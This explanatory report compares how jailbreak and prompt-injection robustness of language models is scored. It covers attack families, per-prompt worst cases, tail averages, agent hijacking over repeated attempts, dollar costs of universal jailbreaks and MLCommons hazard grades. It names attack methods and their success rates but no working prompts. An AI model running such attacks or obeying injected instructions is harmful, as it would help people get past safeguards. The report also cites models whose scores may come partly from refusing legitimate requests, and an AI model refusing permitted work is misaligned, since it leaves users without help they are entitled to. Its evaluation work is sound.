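Fang and colleagues give every attack two labels. The first describes how the attack searches for a prompt, for example by trying random variations or by learning from the model's replies. The second describes how the prompt presents the request, for example in a story, in formal notation such as code, or in an obfuscated form that the model has to decode.

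When attacks on GPT-5.1 are grouped by packaging, the mean success rate is 65.2% for attacks in formal notation and 26.0% for obfuscated attacks. But the two versions of JAIL-CON, an obfuscated attack, succeeded 94% and 90% of the time, while the best reported figure for an attack in formal notation is 78%. The other nine of the 11 obfuscated attacks on the list must have averaged about 11%. A developer who saw only the two means would work on formal notation first.

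Sorting the attacks by search method gives a different result again. Attacks that try random variations averaged 50.9% against GPT-5.1, and attacks that learn from the model's replies averaged 26.8%. The random group has only five attacks, and two are the versions of JAIL-CON, both from one paper. The other three averaged about 24%, so leaving out JAIL-CON would reverse the order of the two families.

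The same responses therefore give GPT-5.1 a minimum-family score of at most 34.8% if the tester groups attacks by packaging, at most 49.1% if the tester groups them by search method, and 6% if every attack is its own family. For GPT-OSS-120B, the model's low total means that the obfuscated family's mean success rate can't be above about 20%, even though the family includes Mousetrap at 82%.

A tester can avoid this by giving each family the success rate of its strongest attack instead of its mean. GPT-5.1's minimum is then 6% however the attacks are grouped. This makes the score more severe and noisier.

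The weakest family also differs between models. Formal notation was the most effective packaging across all ten models, with a mean of 66.0%, but it averaged only 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that developers train commercial assistants to handle code and other structured requests reliably, and that this may also make them more willing to answer harmful requests in that form.

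### Settings within one attack

The May 2026 paper *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, mentioned in the first section, proposes two measures of how results vary across an attack's settings:

- variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate
- union coverage = the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeds

Variant sensitivity is zero if every setting works equally well and approaches one if only a few work at all.

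The paper applies both measures to small open models, using 100 harmful requests and two attacks. It runs PAIR with three sets of instructions for the attacking model and three conversation depths. It runs bijection learning, which teaches the target model a code and then makes the request in that code, with 36 settings. All of the last four columns except variant sensitivity are attack success rates.

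| Attack and model | Mean | Best setting | Any setting | Variant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

Llama 3.1 8B resists bijection learning 97.3% of the time on average and 83% of the time at the attack's most effective setting, but it resists every setting on only 57% of requests. A report could honestly give any of these figures as the model's "resistance to bijection learning."

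PAIR's three sets of instructions succeeded on fairly different requests. At the greatest depth, they succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests against Mistral 7B, and at least one succeeded on 88%. If their failures were independent, that figure would be 93%. Successful attacks overlapped much more on image classifiers trained against several kinds of attack.

Some of the increase may come from trying more often, since 36 settings give an attacker 36 attempts per request. Running the best setting 36 times per request would show how much the variety of settings adds.

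Variant sensitivity has a different weakness, because it depends on which settings the tester includes. Adding 36 useless settings to the Llama 3.1 test would halve the mean and raise the sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.92 without making the attack any more or less dangerous. Union coverage and the best rate wouldn't change. Those two measures seem more useful to a defender, while variant sensitivity is mainly a warning to researchers who compare one attack's best setting with another's default.

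The paper accepts that the best success rate describes what an attacker can do, but recommends reporting the rates for other settings too, because an attacker who can switch settings does better than the best single setting. Existing papers often give rates for several settings, but without results for individual prompts, readers can't calculate the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeds. Cost is a more serious difficulty, and it is why the paper includes no closed commercial models. The paper asks researchers only to report every setting they have tried, not to test more.

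*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* runs each attack with the settings that succeed most often across the models it evaluates. This avoids weak default settings, but the settings that work best overall may not work best against a particular model.

### Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested much newer systems. The original version, from June 2026, covers two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. The pooled rates quoted in the first section come from a later version.

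Franco used four attack families. In tree search (TAP), a second language model explores several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones. PAIR rewrites prompts without a tree. The third family rephrases a request persuasively without using the target model's replies, and the fourth applies six fixed disguises. An automatic scorer flagged apparent successes, and three other language models then judged them by majority vote. The table gives attack success rates from the June version and from a revision with a different panel of judges.

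| Attack family | Opus 4.8, June | Opus 4.8, revised | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, revised | Fable 5.1, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 11.51% | 8.52% | 6.10% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.98% | 7.66% | 4.30% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0.54% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% | not run |

The June results give these resistance rates:

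| Score | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Family average | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| Minimum-family score | 88.5% | 93.9% |

Fixed disguises made up about 70% of all attempts and hardly ever worked, which explains the high pooled averages. They also had six attempts per request, each counted separately. Franco doesn't give a per-prompt worst case, but the totals put bounds on it. There were 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8, so at most that many requests succeeded under some attack, and no attack succeeded for between 79.3% and 88.5% of requests. For Fable 5, the range is 91.0% to 93.9%.

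A software bug stopped the PAIR campaign against Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories. Franco calls the 4.30% success rate a lower bound. This is true of the number of successes, but the rate on the remaining subcategories could have been higher or lower.

The missing half of the PAIR campaign also makes it unclear which attack family Fable 5 resists least. In three harm categories (ethical and social harms, privacy, and physical safety), the published counts and rates imply that PAIR and tree search made equal numbers of attempts. Tree search succeeded 150 times and PAIR 146 times, so the gap between tree search's overall success rate of 6.10% and PAIR's 4.30% may come mostly from the subcategories that PAIR never reached. In the revised results for the same three categories, PAIR succeeded 156 times and tree search 117 times. A full campaign might have made PAIR the family with the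 lowest robustness score.

Topic coverage matters because success rates vary widely by topic within an attack family. In the June results, tree search against Opus 4.8 succeeded on 27.6% of child-safety requests and 3.0% of intellectual-property requests. The PAIR tests didn't cover child safety for either model.

### New judges and a newer model

For the revision, Franco replaced the three judges with five from different companies and required at least four to agree. One of the old judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged responses, so a response needed only one more vote to count as harmful. Under the new panel, the highest attack success rate for any family against Opus 4.8 fell by 3 points, although the model's responses hadn't changed. The new judges still differed, with the strictest labeling 20.0% of the flagged responses harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. Neither panel reviewed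 responses that the automatic scorer had failed to flag, so both versions leave out any successful attacks among them.

Anthropic has since released successors to both models, and Franco's revision adds one of them, Fable 5.1, tested only with tree search and persuasion. Persuasion, which uses a single rephrased message, had a 7.63% success rate against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.42% against Fable 5. It worked nearly as often against Fable 5.1 as a full tree search.

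The minimum barely reflects this change. Over the two families, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 have minimums of 91.3% and 91.5%, a difference well within sampling error. Their averages differ clearly, at 91.8% and 94.2%, because Fable 5.1 is weak on both families and Opus 4.8 is weak on only one. A developer who watched only the minimum would have missed Fable 5.1's second weakness, which is nearly as large as its first.

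The results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 aren't strictly comparable. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, because the old one was no longer the strongest available, and has not retested Fable 5 with the newer one. A stronger attacker could explain some of the increase, but it would not readily explain why tree search's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco treats the direction of the overall change as more reliable than its size.

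The models also differed in how often they replied. Across tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage under that attack came from not answering. Under persuasion, Fable 5 kept its advantage even among answered attempts, with a success rate of 0.7%, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. An attack that gets no answer has still failed, so the rates over all attempts remain the right measure of resistance. But a model that leaves so many attempts unanswered should be tested for over-refusal before anyone calls it better.

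### Single messages and conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, compares attacks in a single message with attacks over several turns of conversation. It reports results for 15 closed models, each tested with 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 470 multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection and testing. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the models.

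| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often against Nova 2 Lite than against any of the other 14 models, but single-message attacks succeeded about a third of the time. If single-message and multi-turn attacks count as two families, its minimum score is 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest minimum, at 89%. GPT-5.4 looks nearly as robust as Opus 4.5 against single-message attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeed against it more than twice as often.

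All three Nova models had much lower attack success rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, so the number of turns can't be the only difference between the tests. With the same requests and opening messages, an attacker with extra turns could hardly have done worse. The two sets of prompts probably differ in difficulty. Conley and Chang also count individual attacks, with about 4.8 per conversation, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeds could be higher than the multi-turn rate. They took the verdicts from Cisco's existing test data without judging the responses again, and Cisco had chosen some prompts because they were likely to succeed. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often real attacks succeed.

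Conley and Chang also divide the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families. Across all 15 models, success rates ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. But within each family, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79.5 percentage points. An average over models hides most of this variation, so a customer choosing one model needs that model's rate for each family. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish these rates with every release.

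They are more cautious about harm categories. Most combinations of model and category had five attacks, so each success changed the rate by 20 percentage points. A minimum over categories with so few attacks would mostly reflect chance. They recommend using the category results only to decide what to test next.

Most of these models now have successors, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4.5 and 4.6. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers some of these successors, but it counts universal jailbreaks instead of giving a rate for each family. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose predecessors had the two highest multi-turn rates in Cisco's test. They found none for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 or Fable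 5.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is compatible with the hundreds of successes that Franco recorded. Tree search and PAIR write new prompts for each request, and an attack that works on 10% of requests is far below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. An attack that works on 70% would also be below it, so a model with a count of zero can still have serious weaknesses. The count also depends on how long the testers searched, so the leaderboard reports a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak for these models and doesn't rule out that one exists.

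## How developers and outside testers report the strongest attacks

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI (2024) used an unusual score, goodness@0.1, in its December system card for o1, a family of models trained to reason at length before answering. The score measures how safely a model responds to the most successful tenth of jailbreak techniques, chosen separately for each prompt.

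### The strongest tenth

The techniques came from StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common jailbreaks. With m techniques and n prompts, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run every technique on a prompt and give each response a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).
2. Average the lowest tenth of those m scores.
3. Do the same for every prompt, and average the results.

Write h for the number of scores in the lowest tenth, and sᵢ₍₁₎ ≤ sᵢ₍₂₎ ≤ … for the scores on prompt i in rising order. Then

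goodness@0.1 = (1/n) × Σᵢ (sᵢ₍₁₎ + … + sᵢ₍ₕ₎) / h

This is a tail average, the mean result over the most successful attacks only. If the tail held all m techniques, the score would be the ordinary average, and if it held only one, the score would be the per-prompt worst case. Each score that a wider tail adds is at least as high as those already in it, so widening the tail can't lower the result. Hence

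per-prompt worst case ≤ goodness@0.1 ≤ average

Here is an invented example with 20 techniques, so that the tail holds two. Every response is either safe or unsafe.

| Prompt | Techniques that succeed | Average | goodness@0.1 | Per-prompt worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 5 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| All three | | 90% | 50% | 33% |

The minimum-family score can be higher or lower than goodness@0.1. If each technique is its own family, the minimum is 33% when the technique that works on B also works on C, and 67% when no technique works on both prompts.

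Goodness@0.1 describes a slightly odd attacker, who can narrow the choice to the best tenth of techniques for each prompt but must then pick one of those at random. The better argument for the score is that it tolerates the judge's mistakes better than the per-prompt worst case does. Suppose a model resists all 20 techniques on every prompt, and the judge wrongly calls 2% of safe responses unsafe. If the errors are independent, the per-prompt worst case drops to about 67%, goodness@0.1 to 80% and the average to 98%.

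Weak attacks can still inflate a tail average. Adding 20 useless techniques to the example widens the tail from two techniques to four and raises goodness@0.1 from 50% to 58%, while the per-prompt worst case stays at 33%. With ten techniques, the tail contains only one technique, so the two scores are equal. Readers therefore need to know how many techniques the tester ran.

OpenAI charted the jailbreak test scores of GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, and wrote that the o1 family improved significantly on GPT-4o, especially on StrongReject. Without jailbreaks, GPT-4o and o1 scored almost the same, giving safe responses to 99% and 100% of the disallowed requests in a standard test set. The improvement on jailbreaks doesn't seem to come from refusing more often, because o1 answered 93% of the harmless requests in that set and GPT-4o answered 91%.

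### From a tail average to results by topic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still uses StrongReject, but reports the share of safe responses in each of four harm categories rather than a score for the strongest tenth of attacks. The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 99.5% to 99.9%, and the faster gpt-5-main scored 93.4% to 97.8%, close to GPT-4o's scores.

The average limits how low the missing score could be. Suppose OpenAI ran every technique on every prompt. The tail can't contain more failures than the whole test does, and it is a tenth of the size, so

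goodness@0.1 ≥ 1 − 10 × (1 − average)

For gpt-5-thinking, goodness@0.1 would be at least 95% in every category, so omitting that score loses little information. For gpt-5-main's weakest category, the score could be anywhere from 34% to 93.4%.

OpenAI's reporting on GPT-6 Astra raises the same question with higher stakes, because Astra is the first model that the company has placed at its Critical level of cybersecurity capability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI stated that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these two figures alongside the results for other kinds of harm:

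| Harm area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra's 91.5% on cyber is its lowest score in any harm area, and cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol's strongest area. The 91.5% pools every kind of attack, and the card doesn't break it down by attack family.

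The lowest resistance rate for any attack family can't be above the overall 91.5%, but it could be far below. A family that makes up a share w of the prompts has a resistance rate of at least 1 − 0.085/w, which is 57.5% for a family with a fifth of the prompts and 15% for one with a tenth. A family with 8.5% of the prompts or less could have succeeded every time. The percentages and confidence intervals are consistent with about 400 cyber prompts, so such a family could have up to about 34 prompts.

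The card gives some evidence that the defence isn't narrow. Attacker models, including OpenAI's automated red-teaming system GPT-Red, wrote the prompts, and half of those in each evaluation came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Even if every failure came from that half, Astra would have resisted 83% of the held-out attacker's prompts. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether the results differed. They would still be weak evidence of how Astra handles an unfamiliar attack family, because two attacker models can write similar prompts.

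The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol needs care because the attackers had been told to get past earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected, as OpenAI points out. Some of Astra's gain could come from having different weak points, and an attacker who searched for prompts against Astra itself would probably do better than 8.5%. However, OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers and other safeguards, so the deployed system should be harder to attack.

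A second test in the card uses attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures the worst case for each prompt across repeated attempts rather than across attack families. OpenAI plots the results against n. Astra did better than the earlier models, and so did GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones.

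### Attempts, tasks and surfaces

Repeated attempts matter especially for AI agents, which read web pages, emails and files while they work. An attacker can hide instructions in that material to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection or agent hijacking. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre advised evaluators to repeat their attacks and to report hijacking results for each task as well as in total. In an average over tasks, sending one pointless message counts the same as giving away a user's files.

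Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports attack success rates by number of attempts. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time within one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for the older Opus 4.5 from an earlier Gray Swan test, for up to 100 attempts. The last column below shows what the success rate would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

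| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If the 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded in almost every scenario, but still failed 37% of the time. Testers can't calculate the measured rates from the single-attempt rate, so they have to run the attempts.

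OpenAI also uses a Gray Swan benchmark and allows 15 attempts. It reports an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card reports 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two cards' rates for the same model differ by 7 percentage points, so the tests weren't the same, and Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable to Opus 5's 2.0%.

Anthropic also separates results by surface, the setting in which the agent works. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.8 card covers four surfaces, and the rates differ by an order of magnitude. In a coding environment, an adaptive attack tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards switched on. For the browser agent, VentureBeat's headline figure is 31% before safeguards. Part of the gap between the two agents may come from the type of attacker, since the browser agent faced professional red-teamers rather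 than software.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate in the browser fell to zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 2.3%. The sample also covers only attacks the red-teamers thought of.

The rate for the coding surface averages over all the attacks the tool ran on it, not over a single attack family, and one of those attacks could succeed much more often than the rest. For jailbreaks, outside tests such as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* give rates by attack family for some of Anthropic's models.

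### The cost of finding a reliable jailbreak

OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tries to measure that effort in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* compares four main models through their developers' public interfaces, so the results reflect the deployed safeguards that OpenAI left out of its own jailbreak test.

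The testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into candidates. They drew 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. There were five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each candidate went through up to three rounds in each domain:

1. Eight harmful requests, of which at least half had to succeed.
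2. Another 24 requests, with the same threshold.
3. The full set of 72 requests, of which at least 75% had to succeed.

A candidate that passed the third round in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
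| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Grok's $58 comes from about $3,700 of testing that found 63 jailbreaks. The $58 and $14,000 averages differ by a factor of at least 240, which is the basis for FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold spread.

The technical report also gives a second estimate, because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. This estimate is roughly the product of three quantities:

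cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates survive the first test and one in 50 is universal. If the first eight requests count towards the 103, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and spends about $44 before the first success. Without the first test, the attacker would spend about $258.

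FAR.AI's full formula also raises the estimated cost when successful candidates are near-copies of each other, since ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate ways in than ten different tricks. This second estimate ranges across domains from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model. Where they found none, the lower bound is $14,200. By these estimates, a universal jailbreak in any domain of the two strongest models costs at least 139 times as much as one in Grok's cheapest domain.

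The two estimates give different weakest domains for Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the average cost, which makes cyber the cheapest domain, at $24. Under the second estimate, chemical is the cheapest of the four domains with any finds, at $102, and cyber is the most expensive, at $206. Both estimates rank the models in the same order.

### A minimum measured in dollars

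Suppose an attacker could look for a reliable jailbreak by any of k methods, with expected costs c₁, …, cₖ. An attacker who knew these costs would choose the cheapest method and pay min(c₁, …, cₖ). This amount is the monetary equivalent of the minimum score across attack families, because a single cheap method makes the model cheap to break even if all the others are expensive.

FAR.AI's headline figures estimate the cost of only one method, random search with its own toolkit. Testing other methods could lower the minimum cost but not raise it. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is therefore closer to an upper bound on the cost for somebody with the same tools. The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound for this method only, and another method might be cheaper.

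Skill makes a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tuned the candidates to any particular model or domain, so a specialist might do better. Skill in testing also matters, because on the second estimate, running the long test on every candidate costs about 5 to 11 times as much as starting with the short test. The dollar figures cover charges for using the model but not the expert's time or the cost of building the toolkit.

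The testers' budget affects the figures for the strongest models. When no candidate jailbreak works, the calculation assumes that the pool could have held about three working ones, the largest expected number compatible at 95% confidence with finding none. Testing twice as many candidates without success would therefore roughly double the bound for the same model. The report gives the same $14,200 bound for every model and domain where testers found no working jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 on biology, so the bound can't show which of them is hardest to break.

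FAR.AI also left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, because they cost too much to run at this scale. The report says such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The lower bound doesn't cover an attacker who uses these adaptive methods.

The automatic judge probably missed some jailbreaks as well. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% on average, just below the threshold. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would average 67%. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because the testers did find ten biological ones for the older Grok 4.3. But the judge's errors may partly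 explain why they found none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI argues that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, since the judge missed similar shares of successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). That supports comparing Gemini with Grok, but the labelled sample contained no real successes against the Claude and GPT models in it, so the judge's miss rate is unknown for the two developers whose models had no recorded universal jailbreaks. Even a high miss rate would be unlikely to hide hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but it could hide one or two.

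## MLCommons: from the lowest grade to a pooled rate

MLCommons, the consortium whose jailbreak benchmark appeared in the first section, also has a benchmark that grades how safely chat models respond to harmful requests. At first it gave each system the grade of its worst category, but the next version switched to a single rate over all responses. The categories are kinds of harm, such as hate or violent crime, not kinds of attack, but a minimum works the same way for both.

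### Version 0.5: the worst grade

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an April 2024 trial version of the benchmark that covers seven hazards, MLCommons' word for sources of harm. The prompts are short, plain requests without jailbreaks, and a classifier called LlamaGuard labels each response as safe or unsafe. The team tested 13 open models and published the results without the models' names.

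A figure such as 5% unsafe responses doesn't say by itself whether a system is risky, so the team compared each system with a reference model. They chose three capable open models as candidates, and for each hazard the candidate with the most unsafe responses became the reference. Each system then received one of five grades per hazard:

| Grade | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.1% or less |
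| Moderate-low | At most half the reference model's share |
| Moderate | Similar to the reference |
| Moderate-high | 2 to 4 times the reference |
| High risk | More than 4 times the reference |

Only the low-risk grade has a fixed threshold. The other thresholds depend on the reference's rate of unsafe responses, which was 0.3% on prompts about indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% on prompts about sex-related crimes. High risk therefore starts at about 1.2% for weapons and 12% for sex-related crimes. A system with 2% unsafe responses on both would be high risk on weapons and moderate on sex-related crimes. These relative thresholds adjust for how often models fail on a hazard, much as Dai and colleagues' competitiveness ratio adjusts for how hard an image attack is to resist, but they don't adjust for how much damage a failure could do.

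Vidgen and colleagues mention that the overall grade could be the most frequent, the highest or the lowest of the seven hazard grades. They chose the lowest, meaning the riskiest, to avoid overstating a system's safety. Five systems received an overall grade of high risk, four moderate and four moderate-low. Three of the five high-risk systems had that grade on every hazard, so they would also have been high risk under a pooled rate. The other two might have received a different grade under another rule.

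Pooling would have worked badly with these prompts because the pooled rate would mostly have reflected results on hate. Of the 43,090 prompts in the test, 27,250 (63%) concerned hate, because the team had inserted the names of many groups into the same templates. Suicide and self-harm had 1,810 (4%).

If a system gave 28 unsafe responses to the 2,290 weapons prompts and none to any others, its weapons rate would be 1.2%, just over four times the reference, and its overall grade would be high risk, the worst grade. Its pooled rate would be 28 out of 43,090, or 0.065%, which is low risk, the best grade.

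But the high-risk grade would rest on little evidence. The team built the weapons prompts by putting 110 phrases into templates, about 21 prompts per phrase, so two badly handled phrases could account for all 28 failures. LlamaGuard was also unreliable. When people checked 1,320 responses, they agreed with only 54% of its "unsafe" labels and found that 13% of the responses it had labeled safe were unsafe. Some of this error cancels out because the team also used LlamaGuard to grade the reference model. Vidgen and colleagues warn readers not to treat the grades as meaningful evidence about any system's safety.

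Each hazard grade itself pooled results across different kinds of user. Some prompts imitated typical users and others malicious or vulnerable ones, and many systems gave more unsafe responses to the malicious and vulnerable users. The mix varied by hazard. Malicious users accounted for 97% of the hate prompts, while the suicide and self-harm prompts were 40% from typical users and the rest from vulnerable ones. A system that failed mainly with vulnerable users could therefore still get a decent grade on suicide and self-harm, even under the worst-grade rule.

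### Version 1.0: one rate over all responses

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, present the full version of the benchmark. It adds five hazards: privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialized advice on subjects such as health and law. The overall grade now depends on all responses together. The calculation has two steps:

- S = 100 × unsafe responses / all responses
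- S* = S for the system / S for the reference

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* is 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

MLCommons takes the reference from the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, using whichever has the higher rate of unsafe responses. It applies the same formula to each hazard separately, so every system also gets 12 hazard grades.

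The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. The pooled average therefore equals the mean of the hazard rates, and hate counts for 8% of the total, down from 63% with the earlier prompts. This fixes the worst problem with pooling those prompts, but a strong result on one hazard can still offset a weak result on another.

Suppose the reference gives unsafe responses to 5% of prompts on every hazard. A system gives them to 2% of prompts on 11 hazards and to 30% of prompts about weapons:

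- overall: (11 × 20 + 300) / 12,000 = 4.3%, so S* = 0.87 and the grade is Good
- weapons: 30% / 5% = 6, so the grade is Poor

This system would get an overall grade of Poor under the old rule. Under the new one, its failure rate on weapons prompts could rise to 67% before its overall grade dropped to Fair. If it never failed on the other 11 hazards, it could fail on 30% of weapons prompts and still get a Very Good.

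Hazards on which models seldom fail have even less influence on the pooled rate. If the reference rate for weapons were 1%, 30 unsafe responses would be enough to make a system Poor on weapons but would add only a quarter of a percentage point to its pooled rate. In version 0.5, weapons had the lowest reference rate of the seven hazards. The pooled rate counts each unsafe response on weapons the same as an explicit story or medical advice without a disclaimer.

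In describing the grading, Ghosh and colleagues give no reason for dropping the worst-grade rule. They want one overall grade for nontechnical people making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy or release a system, and hazard grades for people who need to know its strengths and weaknesses. Either the worst-grade rule or the pooled rate could produce that overall grade.

Noise is one plausible reason. Suppose a system's true rate is 6% on every hazard and the reference is fixed at 5%, so its true grade is Good on all 12 hazards. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, there is about a 30% chance that at least one measured rate reaches 7.5%, the threshold for Fair. Under the old rule, the overall grade would then be Fair. Going from seven hazards to 12 would have made this error more likely. The pooled rate has practically no chance of reaching 7.5%.

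The judge adds to the uncertainty. MLCommons replaced LlamaGuard with a group of models tuned to let few unsafe responses through, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues consider this the largest source of error and say a system's error band can span several grades. The same bias affects the reference, which helps with the comparison, but if the judge misclassifies one system's answers on one hazard, that error could decide that system's whole grade under a worst-grade rule.

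Another possible reason is that not every hazard matters in every product. Ghosh and colleagues note that some developers want their systems to produce sexual content, and let users of the standard leave that category out. If MLCommons had kept both the category and the old rule, a system could have received a Poor grade overall for doing what its developer intended.

None of these reasons required MLCommons to give up the minimum. It could have used more prompts per hazard or left sexual content out of the minimum. But pooling is simpler, and MLCommons also publishes all 12 hazard grades alongside the overall grades, so readers can still find the lowest. However, the overall grade is meant for nontechnical readers, who are probably the least likely to check the hazard grades.

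The hazard grades are also flawed because MLCommons assigns each unsafe response to the hazard of its prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads a system to help with fraud, the failure counts under defamation. This doesn't affect the pooled rate, but the hazard with the lowest grade might not be the one the system handles worst.

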